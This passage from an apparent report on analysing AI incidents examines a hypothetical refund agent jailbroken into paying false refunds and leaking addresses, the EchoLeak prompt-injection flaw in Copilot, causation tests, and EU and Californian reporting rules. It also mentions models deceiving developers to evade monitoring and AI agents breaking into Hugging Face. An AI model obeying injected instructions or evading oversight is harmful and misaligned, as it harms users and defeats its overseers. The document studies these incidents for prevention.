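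EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant, shows why investigators may need internal evidence to establish a cause. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, the public documents fit two explanations. Copilot may have failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The first would call for better separation of trusted and untrusted text, while the second would suggest a problem with the model's refusals. To decide between them, and to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the logs, the reasoning traces and the records of changes to Copilot's defences.

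Evidence may also be deleted before anyone investigates. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements to store nothing. The retailer's accountant noticed the refunds within three days, but if the first sign had been a complaint about a leaked address two months later, the model supplier might no longer have had the conversation. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an investigation begins, or set a longer one from the start where incidents are more likely or could be more severe.

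### Why public databases rarely have it

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles. Journalists can learn about a fraud from the police or a victim, but they seldom see a company's configuration log. A news story about the refund agent would probably mention the customer and the refunds, and perhaps the hurried launch. It would be less likely to mention the approval step, and it would mention the mailbox only if an employee told a journalist about it.

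Outsiders therefore have to infer causes. In *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor infer the technical causes of incidents in the AI Incident Database and label each one "known" or "potential". They attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities, for example, to "distributional bias". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that better evidence could narrow such a cause down, for example by showing whether the instructions to the people who rated a model's answers had introduced a bias.

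Turri and Dzombak (2022), in *Why We Need to Know More*, compared three public databases and found that the databases focused on where an incident happened and in which sector, with little about causes. They warn that a scheme built mostly on observable features makes underlying factors hard to find. They also think AI incidents need longer and more detailed timelines than older kinds of incident, because developers retrain models and change datasets, and each change may matter later.

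Even a cooperative company may hold only part of the evidence. The retailer has the payment records, its model supplier may have the reasoning traces, and only the customer knows how many other retailers' agents the jailbreak worked on. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use collisions between aircraft and wildlife to show the value of asking several parties. Citing Dolbeer (2015), they report that air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the US aviation regulator's database and added information to another 7 per cent that others had already submitted.

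### From a line to a graph

The simplest drawing of the refund-agent case is a line:

Rival launches → retailer launches early → staff switch off approval → customer jailbreaks the agent → model complies → agent pays false refunds

The line shows the events in the right order but suggests that switching off the approval step caused the jailbreak. It also has no place for the mailbox or the addresses. A graph solves these problems because an entry can have several causes and several effects. In the graph below, the early launch contributes to both the missing approval step and the unread alerts.

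| Link | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's launch → early launch | Documented | The minutes give the rival as the reason |
| Early launch → approval step off | Inferred | Staff made the change eight days after the decision, but the log gives no reason |
| Early launch → alerts unread | Inferred | Staff chose the mailbox shortly before the launch, and nobody was responsible for it |
| Customer's messages → model complies | Documented | The agent refused a plain request and complied after the jailbreak |
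| Model complies → addresses revealed | Documented | Chat log |
| Model complies → false refunds paid | Documented | Chat log and payment records |
| Approval step off → large false refunds paid | Inferred | Assumes that the person approving would have spotted the fraud |
| Alerts unread → refunds continue | Inferred | Assumes that someone on duty would have acted |

All four inferred links concern the retailer's organisation, while three of the four documented ones concern the customer and the model. This pattern is probably common, because software records messages and payments automatically but people seldom write down why they skipped a safeguard. A coder who counted only documented links would be left with misuse, malfunction and an early launch that appeared to have no effect. Keeping the inferred links and labelling them as inferred avoids that bias without presenting guesses as facts.

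Investigators can also check an inferred link. They could ask the staff why they switched off the approval step, or find out whether staff also switched it off before the retailer's unhurried launches. If so, the early launch is a weaker explanation than it seemed.

Other industries have drawn such graphs, called "events and causal factors" charts, for decades. *Alternative Causal Analysis Techniques*, a handbook chapter on investigating failures in high-technology systems, describes two ways to extend them. In barrier analysis, investigators examine the protections that should have prevented the harm, and in change analysis, they compare what happened with what would normally happen. Either would help them notice the missing approval step, which is easy to overlook because it is something that did not happen. Investigators then separate the causes from the background by asking what would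 have happened without each factor.

### Fault trees

A *fault tree* is a stricter kind of graph. It puts the harm at the top and the failures that could produce it below, joined by gates. An AND gate requires all the failures under it to occur together, while an OR gate requires only one.

A large false refund requires three conditions, joined by an AND gate: a customer attempts a jailbreak, the model complies, and nobody checks the refund. Revealing an address requires only the first two. If the retailer's website also had the bug imagined earlier, an address could be revealed either by the bug or by those two conditions together, so an OR gate would join them.

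Engineers use these trees to find *minimal cut sets*, the smallest combinations of failures that are enough to cause the harm at the top. The exposure of addresses has two minimal cut sets: the jailbreak attempt together with the model's compliance, and the website bug alone. The cut sets depend on which harm is at the top. If an analyst puts "any harm to the retailer or its customers" there and leaves the bug aside, the only minimal cut set is the attempt plus the compliance, because those two are enough to expose an address. The missing approval step drops out, although it was necessary for the large refunds. Drawing a separate tree for each harm keeps that step in the analysis.

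Minimal cut sets describe what can go wrong, but after an incident investigators want to know what actually happened. *Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) applies a formal theory of causation so that fault trees can help answer that question too.

Fault trees also allow calculations, but multiplying the probabilities at an AND gate can produce an even larger error than in the earlier example of rushed launches. Suppose that two safeguards each fail in 10 per cent of launches. If they failed independently, both would fail in 1 per cent. But if 10 per cent of launches are rushed, and each safeguard fails in 60 per cent of those and about 4.4 per cent of the others, both fail in about 3.8 per cent of launches (0.1 × 0.6² + 0.9 × 0.044²), nearly four times as many. As before, this assumes that the safeguards fail independently within the rushed launches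 and within the others. The table extends the example to a third safeguard with the same failure rates.

| Outcome | If failures are independent | If rushed launches are a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of two safeguards fails (OR) | 19% | 16.2% |
| Both of two fail (AND) | 1% | 3.8% |
| All three of three fail (AND) | 0.1% | 2.2% |

The common cause lowers the share of launches with any failure, and it changes which remedy looks best. If the safeguards failed independently, adding a third would make complete failure ten times rarer. With the common cause, a third safeguard reduces complete failure only from 3.8 to 2.2 per cent. Stopping rushed launches and keeping two safeguards would reduce it to about 0.2 per cent, but only if the rush itself causes the failures. If careless managers cause both the rush and the missing safeguards, a later launch date would help much less.

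A fault tree for the refund agent should therefore show the early launch as an input to both the missing approval step and the unread alerts.

### Language models and the search for causes

Drawing a graph or tree by hand for every incident takes a lot of time. In *Root Cause Analysis of AI Safety Incidents*, a project for an AI alignment course, Mylius (2024) proposed using language models to read incident reports and infer possible causes, and demonstrated the approach with fault trees. The aim was to collect causes from many past incidents and use them to decide which risks to reduce first.

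Later work has mostly produced labels. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to classify the whole AI Incident Database by risk and severity, with a short justification for each decision. Spot checks suggested that the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20 per cent of incidents. Some disagreements were much larger, and Mylius traced some of those to inconsistent or sparse reports. A better model could read such reports more carefully, but it could not recover information missing from them, such as a configuration log that no journalist had seen.

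The tool became the MIT AI Incident Tracker. MIT's page for browsing incidents now lists possible causes that a model has identified for each one. This revives part of the 2024 idea, but a list does not show which causes had to occur together or which led to others. There is also little evidence that the lists are right. In June 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative compared eight models with two human experts on ten incidents. The comparison covered severity, regulatory risk level and the tracker's risk categories, but not the lists of causes.

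A model may be worse at structuring a fault tree than at listing the failures in it. Researchers at the University of York built a fault-tree assistant on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and found that it sometimes did not follow their instructions on how to treat redundant parts. In their example of two air-conditioning units, an AND gate in the wrong place suggests a backup that does not exist, while a wrong OR gate makes the system look much more fragile than it is. For the two safeguards above, assuming independence, the same mistake would change the calculated probability from 19 per cent to 1 per cent or the reverse. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4, so its error rate is a poor guide to theirs, but a human reviewer should still check the gates before the wording.

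### Feedback and control

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has criticised chains of events for decades, most fully in the book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). Leveson argues that the choice of where a chain starts is arbitrary and often depends on whom the investigator is ready to blame. A chain also runs in one direction, so it represents feedback badly. And it encourages people to look for something that broke, although accidents can happen when every component works as specified but the components interact in ways nobody planned for.

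Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Managers, staff, software and regulators each keep some part of a system within safe limits, and they need accurate information to do it. An accident means this control was inadequate. *CAST* (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), Leveson's method for investigating accidents, has five parts. Investigators collect the basic facts, map the control structure, and examine what each person or component did and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for weaknesses in the structure as a whole, such as poor communication or a weak safety culture, and recommend changes.

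At the retailer, senior managers set the launch date, an operations team sets the agent's permissions, and the agent issues refunds. Information should flow back up through alerts, refund totals and complaints. The unread mailbox, which is one entry among several in the graph, is a broken feedback channel in a CAST analysis, and the investigator would also ask what other information the managers received. Suppose they saw only customer-satisfaction scores, which rose because the agent paid refunds so quickly. The missing approval step would then have helped raise the scores, and the higher scores would have given the managers a reason to leave it out. A chain that ends with the fraud could easily miss this loop.

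Leveson's related method, STPA, looks for such weaknesses before an accident. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to advanced AI because the leading companies' safety frameworks did not describe in detail any structured way of finding hazards.

Leveson's criticism is convincing when applied to a single line of causes, but only partly convincing when applied to a graph. A graph can include organisational causes, and it can even show a loop if its entries are dated. For example, it could show that approval was off in the first week, scores were high in the second, and approval was still off in the third. But an investigator has to suspect the loop before drawing it, and CAST is better at leading them to suspect it. CAST is also more demanding, because investigators need interviews and internal documents to find out why a decision seemed reasonable,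 and someone working from news reports doesn't have these.

Chains and graphs still have advantages for classification. Each link is a separate claim that someone else can check, and the dates can show that a suspected cause came too late to have caused the harm. An outsider can draw part of a chain and mark the rest as unknown. It is sensible to draw the dated graph for every incident a coder has to label, and to add a CAST analysis where the harm is serious and the organisation cooperates.

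### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced AI models to report serious incidents, and the European Commission's voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a provider reports, to the best of its knowledge, the incident's start and end dates, the harm and its victims, and "the chain of events that (directly or indirectly) led to the serious incident". It also submits a root cause analysis, which covers the model's outputs and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

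The provider's first report should include the chain of events, but the root cause analysis can come later. From the day it learns of its model's involvement, the provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It then updates an unresolved case at least every four weeks and submits a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

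This order makes sense because people can usually establish a sequence before they can explain it. The first version of a chain will contain guesses, and the code tells providers to record which information they do not yet have. It also requires them to keep their documentation for at least five years. The European Commission's text explains that evidence can be scattered, overwritten or lost by the time a provider hears of an incident, so companies need to start collecting it beforehand.

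The Commission published a template for serious-incident reports in November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Herbosch considers the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to be reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026).

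The required root cause analysis is about why the model produced its outputs, so for an incident like the refund agent's it would cover the jailbreak and the model's compliance. The missing approval step and the unread mailbox did not contribute to any output, so they would fit only in the chain of events. The retailer holds the records of both, but the code binds the company that supplies the model. Unless the retailer shares its configuration log and the minutes of its meeting, the supplier's report will begin with the customer's first message.

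## Testing which conditions made a difference

A timeline also includes events that did not cause the harm. The first alert reached the retailer's mailbox at 21:58 on 24 March, which helps to show what staff could have prevented, but the alert did not help cause the fraud. To identify causes, investigators usually start with the *but-for test*, under which something is a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so each answer depends on an assumption.

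### The but-for test on the refund agent

| Fact removed | What would have changed | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's jailbreak | No false refunds, no addresses revealed | Nobody else would have tried it that night |
| The model's compliance | No false refunds, no addresses revealed | The customer would not have found another jailbreak that worked |
| Approval step switched off | No large false refunds, but addresses still revealed | The person approving would have spotted the fraud |
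| Early launch | No fraud on 24 March | None for that date; for a later fraud, that three more weeks would have led to better safeguards |
| Alerts sent to an unread mailbox | First refund still paid, most later ones stopped | Someone on duty would have acted on the alert |

All five facts pass the test for at least some of the harm, but some of these results are less certain than they seem. With the approval step on, the customer might have asked for many small refunds instead, and the retailer could have lost just as much money. The mailbox might also have mattered for the addresses, because the first alert arrived 17 minutes before the agent revealed an address. But someone would have had to shut down the whole agent within those 17 minutes, because disabling only the refund tool, as staff did on 27 March, would not have protected the addresses.

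The early launch passes the test too easily. If the agent had gone live on 6 April as planned, it could not have paid a false refund on 24 March. Similarly, a driver who leaves home ten minutes early and is hit by a falling tree would have been safe leaving on time, but leaving early is not dangerous. A more useful test is whether the same fraud would have worked against an agent launched on 6 April. It would have if staff had not used the extra weeks to turn on the approval step. A coder should therefore describe the harm in general terms, such as "a customer defrauds the agent soon after launch", before testing any condition that only changed the date.

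Investigators can check some of the assumptions by experiment. The model's supplier could rerun the conversation on the same version, several times with the jailbreak and several times without it, because the model's answers vary. If the agent complied in 18 of 20 runs with the jailbreak and in none without it, the jailbreak almost certainly made the difference. The retailer could mix false refund requests with real ones and count how many of the false ones its staff catch. Volvo ran this kind of test when it simulated the Tempe crash with its own emergency braking switched on.

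No similar experiment exists for the early launch. The retailer can compare it with its other launches, but those will differ in many ways besides the hurry.

### Where the but-for test fails

Suppose the customer's message contained two jailbreaks, a forged note from a manager and a role-playing game, and either alone would have made the agent comply. By the but-for test, neither jailbreak caused the harm, because removing just one would not have changed the outcome. But the agent would have refused a message that contained neither.

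This problem is more serious when it involves safeguards. Suppose nobody read the alert mailbox and nobody on duty at night had permission to disable the agent. Fixing only one of these failures would not have helped, because whoever read the alert could not have acted on it, and whoever had permission would not have known to use it. The team responsible for each failure can therefore blame the other failure. A similar puzzle arises in law when a car has defective brakes but the driver never pressed them.

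The test can also miss several small contributions. Suppose the retailer left out five safeguards, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of stopping the fraud. An investigator who requires "more likely than not" would reject each omission as a cause, but the chance that at least one of the safeguards would have stopped the fraud is 83 per cent (1 − 0.7⁵). It's therefore worth testing missing safeguards as a group before rejecting them one at a time.

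### Mackie's INUS condition and Wright's NESS test

The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed a less demanding standard in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). In Mackie's account, a cause is typically an *INUS condition*, an **i**nsufficient but **n**ecessary part of a condition that is itself **u**nnecessary but **s**ufficient for the result.

The missing approval step is an INUS condition of the large refunds, meaning an insufficient but necessary part of a combination that was unnecessary but sufficient. The missing step could not have caused the refunds by itself. Together with the customer's attempt and the model's compliance, it was enough to cause them, and the other two would not have been enough without it. The combination was unnecessary because a dishonest employee could have paid the same refunds. In a fault tree, a combination like this is a minimal cut set.

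Each of the two jailbreaks is also an INUS condition, because each belongs to a combination that was enough to make the agent comply. But Mackie held that such a condition caused a result on a particular occasion only if no sufficient combination without it was present. Here both combinations were present, so neither jailbreak counts as the cause on Mackie's account.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed a test without that requirement in *Causation in Tort Law* (1985), building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the *NESS test*, something is a cause if it was a **n**ecessary **e**lement of a **s**ufficient **s**et of conditions that actually existed. To test whether the forged note was a cause, an investigator considers a set containing the note, the model's weakness to such notes and the agent's access to addresses, but not the role-playing game. That set was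 enough to expose an address but would not have been without the note, so the note is a cause. The same reasoning applies to the game.

Under the NESS test, the unread mailbox and the missing permission both seem to count as causes too, since each was enough to ensure that nobody intervened. Some legal theorists would disagree. In the case of the car, they count only the driver's failure to brake, because the defective brakes were never used. That may be right for a court deciding who pays, but an incident database should record both failures, because repairing only the mailbox or only the permission would leave the refunds unprotected.

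Sufficiency has its own problem, which Mackie recognised, because conditions can reliably occur together without causing each other. If the rush also left spelling mistakes in the agent's greeting, and every launch with such mistakes also lacked an approval step, the mistakes would guarantee a missing approval step without causing it. Correcting the spelling would not add the step. Wright's test avoids this problem only if the investigator already knows which connections are causal.

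### Holding other facts fixed

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl base their definition of a cause on those connections. *Causes and Explanations* (2005) represents them with a *structural model*, a set of equations for how each fact depends on others. Changing a fact in the model changes only what depends on it, so correcting the spelling leaves the approval step off.

In a simplified version that Halpern published in 2015, a fact or group of facts caused a harm if it meets three conditions:

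1. The fact and the harm both occurred.
2. With some other facts held as they actually were, if necessary, changing this fact would have prevented the harm.
3. No smaller part of the fact or group meets the second condition.

Suppose the customer had a backup jailbreak that would also have worked, but never sent it because the first one succeeded. The but-for test then gives the strange result that the first jailbreak was not a cause, because without it the customer would have sent the backup and obtained the addresses anyway.

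Let *F* be 1 if the first jailbreak works, *B* be 1 if the backup works, and *H* be 1 if the agent reveals the addresses. The equations are:

*B* = 1 − *F*
*H* = max(*F*, *B*)

In the actual case, *F* = 1, *B* = 0 and *H* = 1. Changing *F* to 0 makes *B* equal to 1, so *H* stays at 1 and the but-for test fails to identify the first jailbreak as a cause. Halpern and Pearl's definition allows the investigator to hold *B* at 0, because the customer never sent the backup. With *B* fixed, changing *F* to 0 makes *H* equal to 0, so the first jailbreak is a cause. The backup is not a cause, since it never happened.

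If the investigator removes one of the message's two jailbreaks and holds the other fixed as it actually was, the harm still occurs, because the other jailbreak was present. Only removing both prevents the harm, so under the 2015 version the pair is the cause and each jailbreak is part of it. Under the 2005 version, the investigator can also, with certain restrictions, set other facts to values they did not have, so each jailbreak is a cause by itself. A coder would record both jailbreaks under either version.

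The definition is precise, but its answers are only as reliable as the equations. For the refund agent, the equations would come from the causal graph, in which the link from the early launch to the missing approval step is only inferred. If that link is wrong, so is any conclusion about the early launch that depends on it. Most coders will never need to write out equations, but asking what to hold fixed is useful whenever someone argues that "it would have happened anyway".

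### Degree of responsibility

Hana Chockler and Halpern quantified this idea in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). A cause's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change for the harm to depend on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

With two jailbreaks in the message, *k* is 1 for the forged note because removing the role-playing game makes the note decisive. The note's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/2. With three such jailbreaks, it would be 1/3. In Chockler and Halpern's election example, if a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote was decisive, so each vote's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes has a degree of 1.

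In the original refund case, changing any one of three conditions alone would have prevented the large refunds: the customer's attempt, the model's compliance or the missing approval step. Each therefore has a degree of 1. The degrees add up to 3, so they are not percentages of the harm and should not be used to divide an incident among its causes when counting.

The measure is also awkward to apply to organisations, because each failure can get a lower degree when there are more of them. If the mailbox and the missing permission each ensured that nobody intervened, each has a degree of 1/2. If the retailer had neglected ten things, any one of which was enough to prevent a response, each would have a degree of only 1/10. The degree measures how far the harm was from depending on a single failure, so a low value can mean that an organisation had neglected almost everything.

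### Causing a harm and deserving blame for it

Even a degree of responsibility of 1 does not imply wrongdoing. According to the minutes, the retailer's managers moved their launch because of the rival's, so the rival's launch helped to cause whatever the hurry caused. But the rival did nothing wrong by releasing a product. Someone can also be blameworthy without causing harm. If another customer tried the same fraud and the agent refused, that customer behaved badly but caused no loss.

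Blame depends partly on what people could have known. Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame* as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to bear, given their beliefs before acting. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, while each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

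Suppose the staff who switched off the approval step thought this had a 1 in 20 chance of letting a large fraud through. Their degree of blame would be 0.05, although their degree of responsibility for the large refunds is 1. If reports of similar frauds should have led them to expect an even chance, 0.5 would be fairer. The calculation leaves out much that matters morally, such as whether a manager ordered the change and whether the staff could have refused.

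Organisations may withhold facts if they expect a causal label to count as an admission. The European Commission's reporting template for advanced general-purpose models makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. An incident database needs a similar statement next to its cause field. Any record of legal or moral fault should go in a separate field with its own evidence.

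### True causes that are not worth recording

Nobody would have lost anything if the agent hadn't existed, the customer hadn't had an account, or the retailer's servers had lacked electricity. All three conditions are therefore causes under every test above. A coder who recorded such conditions would fill the database with entries that are the same for almost every incident.

Hart and Honoré observed that people usually pick out deliberate human acts or departures from what is normal as causes. Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock later added a ranking by normality to the formal definition. For incidents, a coder could record a condition as a cause if it departed from how things should have been and someone could have changed it. By this standard, the coder would record the missing approval step but not the electricity.

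It is better to compare conditions with how things should have been than with how things usually are. If every retailer hurries its launches, a hurried launch is normal, and a coder looking for unusual conditions would leave out competitive pressure in the industries where it is strongest. The right list also depends on who will use it. The agent's ability to pay refunds is background for a team repairing that agent, but it matters to a company deciding whether to let any agent pay refunds.

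In practice, a coder can test each entry on the timeline as follows:

1. Name one harm and describe it without its exact date.
2. Ask whether the harm would probably have occurred without the entry, and write down the assumption behind the answer.
3. If it would have occurred anyway, look for the substitute. If the substitute was also present, count both as causes. If it never came into play, leave it out and repeat the test.
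4. Drop causes that nobody using the record could reasonably want to change.

In step 3, the coder should apply a looser test to safeguards than to other conditions, keeping every gap that someone would have to close to prevent a repeat, even if it didn't affect this incident.

### The EU's draft guidance on serious incidents

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* uses a but-for test, under which an incident or malfunction is a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link before a provider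 must report.

Under the draft, an AI system can cause harm indirectly, even when a human decision comes between its output and the harm. In one example, an AI system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a doctor relies on the analysis and makes the wrong diagnosis, and the patient is harmed. In another, a recruitment system discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer considers only those who remain.

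In the refund agent case, the Commission's test applies to the model's compliance, which passes. It still passes if the message contains two jailbreaks, because either one leads to the same malfunction. The result is less clear if a website bug was exposing the same addresses that evening. A provider could argue that the addresses would have become public anyway, while a regulator could answer that the exposure "in its concrete form", to this customer through this conversation, depended on the model.

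The draft then limits its causation rule to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way. It excludes incidents due to "wrong, unexpected use and unexpected errors by the system-users". The jailbreak was wrong use, but it was hardly unexpected, since people have been jailbreaking chatbots for years. If the exclusion requires use to be both wrong and unexpected, the refund case stays within the rule. The draft's definition of malfunction supports this reading, because it includes a system's failure, under reasonably foreseeable misuse, to perform as the provider stated.

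The recitals of a later EU law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also support it, though only by analogy. The regulation bans AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Its recitals treat some circumvention of safeguards as reasonably foreseeable, if it needs no significant technical modification, and state that providers should take it into account.

A completely new kind of jailbreak would be harder to classify. The harm would be due to both unexpected use and a malfunction, and the draft does not explain what "due to" means when a harm has several causes.

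| Meaning of "due to" unexpected use | Result for a fraud using a new kind of jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Unexpected use was a cause | Excluded, even if the model's safeguards were poor |
| Unexpected use was the main cause | Depends on how someone ranks the customer against the model |
| Unexpected use was the only cause | Included, because the model's compliance was also a cause |

If the exclusion applies whenever unexpected use is one of the causes, a provider with weak safeguards can avoid reporting whenever an attacker does something new. If unexpected use has to be the only cause, the exclusion removes almost no additional harms, because the but-for test already excludes those that the AI system did not help to cause. Ranking the causes would bring back all the problems of choosing a "main cause" for a database.

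The exclusion could also apply because of the retailer's conduct, since the draft does not define "system-users" and the term could include the company that deploys a system as well as the customer who talks to it. If the supplier's instructions required human approval for large refunds, the supplier could describe the retailer's decision to switch off that approval as wrong and unexpected use. The deployment context would then be a reason not to report the incident, even though a regulator would need to know about it to prevent another. The Commission could solve both problems in the final text by limiting the exclusion to cases in which unexpected use was the only cause and requiring reports to list user error as a contributing factor.

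The refund agent would actually fall outside these rules for simpler reasons. Retail refunds are not among the high-risk uses described in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview, which are mostly in areas such as infrastructure, education, employment and essential services. The harms might also be too small. The draft limits reportable violations of fundamental rights to significant, large-scale ones, and a handful of leaked addresses would probably not qualify. Its test for serious property damage is based on whether the property is still usable and how the damage compares with the purchase price, which makes little sense for stolen money.

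Under the Act, the provider of a high-risk system must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates, new configurations and modified log files. The rule is useful well beyond high-risk systems. The best test of what a jailbreak contributed is to rerun the conversation on the version that failed, and a rushed repair can make that impossible.

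### When the EU rules apply

The European Commission published draft guidance on serious AI incidents on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance*), but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

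Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the law's classification rules and main requirements for high-risk systems. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up the responsible authorities.

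The reporting duty is in a different chapter of the Act, one that the postponement does not mention. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their original dates. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly lists serious-incident reporting as applicable since 2 August 2026 for AI in certain regulated products.

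It is less clear who has to report. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the postponed part. The amended Act also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when that part begins to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a company selling a recruitment system in 2026 would have no duty to report until it made such a change after 2 December 2027. Providers may therefore disagree about whether Article 73 already applies to them, and a lack of reports in late 2026 would be poor evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

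### Listed events in California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, the most advanced general-purpose models, and takes a different approach. Instead of a general test of causation, it has a list of "critical safety incidents", which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
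- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers must report such an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York adopted the same definition in its RAISE Act. An earlier version of that law tied its definition to critical harm, which meant death or serious injury of at least 100 people or a billion dollars in damage.

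Nothing in the refund case is on SB 53's list, so the model's developer would not have to report the fraud under that law, however many causes it had. But unlike the Commission's draft, SB 53's definition does not exclude misuse. Stealing a model's weights, for example, is misuse that can trigger a report.

A definition that lists events still needs a test for causation, because most of the listed events have to result in harm. Suppose a thief uses stolen weights to plan an attack that kills someone, and a freely available model would have given the same help. The theft did not result in the death under the but-for test, but it did under the NESS test, because the stolen model was a necessary element of the set of conditions that actually led to the attack. The definition does not specify which test to use.

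The clause on deception avoids this difficulty because it applies even if nobody is harmed. A developer that catches its model evading monitoring may have to report it in California, while the EU's definition of a serious incident would not apply unless harm followed. The reverse is true when a hospital patient dies after an AI system misreads a scan and a doctor relies on the result. The Commission's draft treats the error as an indirect cause, but California's list does not include an ordinary misreading.

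## Recording several labels without losing how they connect

A coder who has reconstructed the refund-agent incident and tested its causes has five factors to record. Single-category coding would lose four of them. *Multi-label coding* keeps all five by giving an incident every label that applies in a field. Several existing schemes do this for at least some fields, but they mostly store the labels as a list, which does not show whose intention goes with which act.

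### What existing schemes can record

The OECD's reporting framework has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory. Criterion 3, one of the mandatory ones, covers how the AI system is related to the incident. Perset and colleagues define six possible links and ask reporters to select all that apply.

| Link | Meaning | Fit with the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system's malfunction or wrong output was the primary reason | Yes, the model complied |
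| Contributing factor | The system played a secondary role | Only if the coder considers the customer the primary reason |
| Failure to act | The system missed something it should have handled | Arguable, since the agent did not stop the fraud |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | A user depended on the system too much, or used it maliciously | Yes, the customer |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake | Yes for the mailbox, doubtful for the approval step |
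| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law | No, because it did not work as intended |

A careful coder would tick three of these, and a more lenient one could argue for five. The early launch fits none of them, so it would have to go under "Other".

The fourth link covers both mistakes and deliberate misuse. In the OECD's examples, a doctor who accepts a wrong treatment suggestion gets the same label as someone who uses facial recognition to watch people without their consent, although the doctor may need training or a better interface and the other person should probably lose access. The reporter can explain the choice in a text box. A separate checkbox, criterion 13, covers use in an "unintended/wrongful way", but it also groups innocent users with malicious ones. Other checkboxes cover the training data, the model and interactions between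 AI systems. Nothing connects the ticks, so a reader who sees both "human error" and "intentional misuse" can't tell whether one person or two were involved.

The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy is better at showing why a coder chose a label. A coder records what the system was for, which technologies it used and which technical problems caused the failure. The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page defines a "known" failure as one that almost certainly contributed and a "potential" failure as one that probably did. In the workflow Pittaras and McGregor describe, the coder also links each label to a passage in a news report and can add a comment explaining the choice. Their example is a Facebook translation that turned a Palestinian man's "good morning" into "attack them", after which Israeli police arrested him. One label is "Limited Training Data", and one of the passages is about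 how hard Arabic's many dialects are for translation software.

For the refund agent, GMF could record the goal "Chatbot" and perhaps the failure "Unsafe Exposure or Access", with a passage from the chat log. GMF covers only technical causes, so it has no place for the customer's intention or the retailer's decisions. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, including AI governance and human factors.

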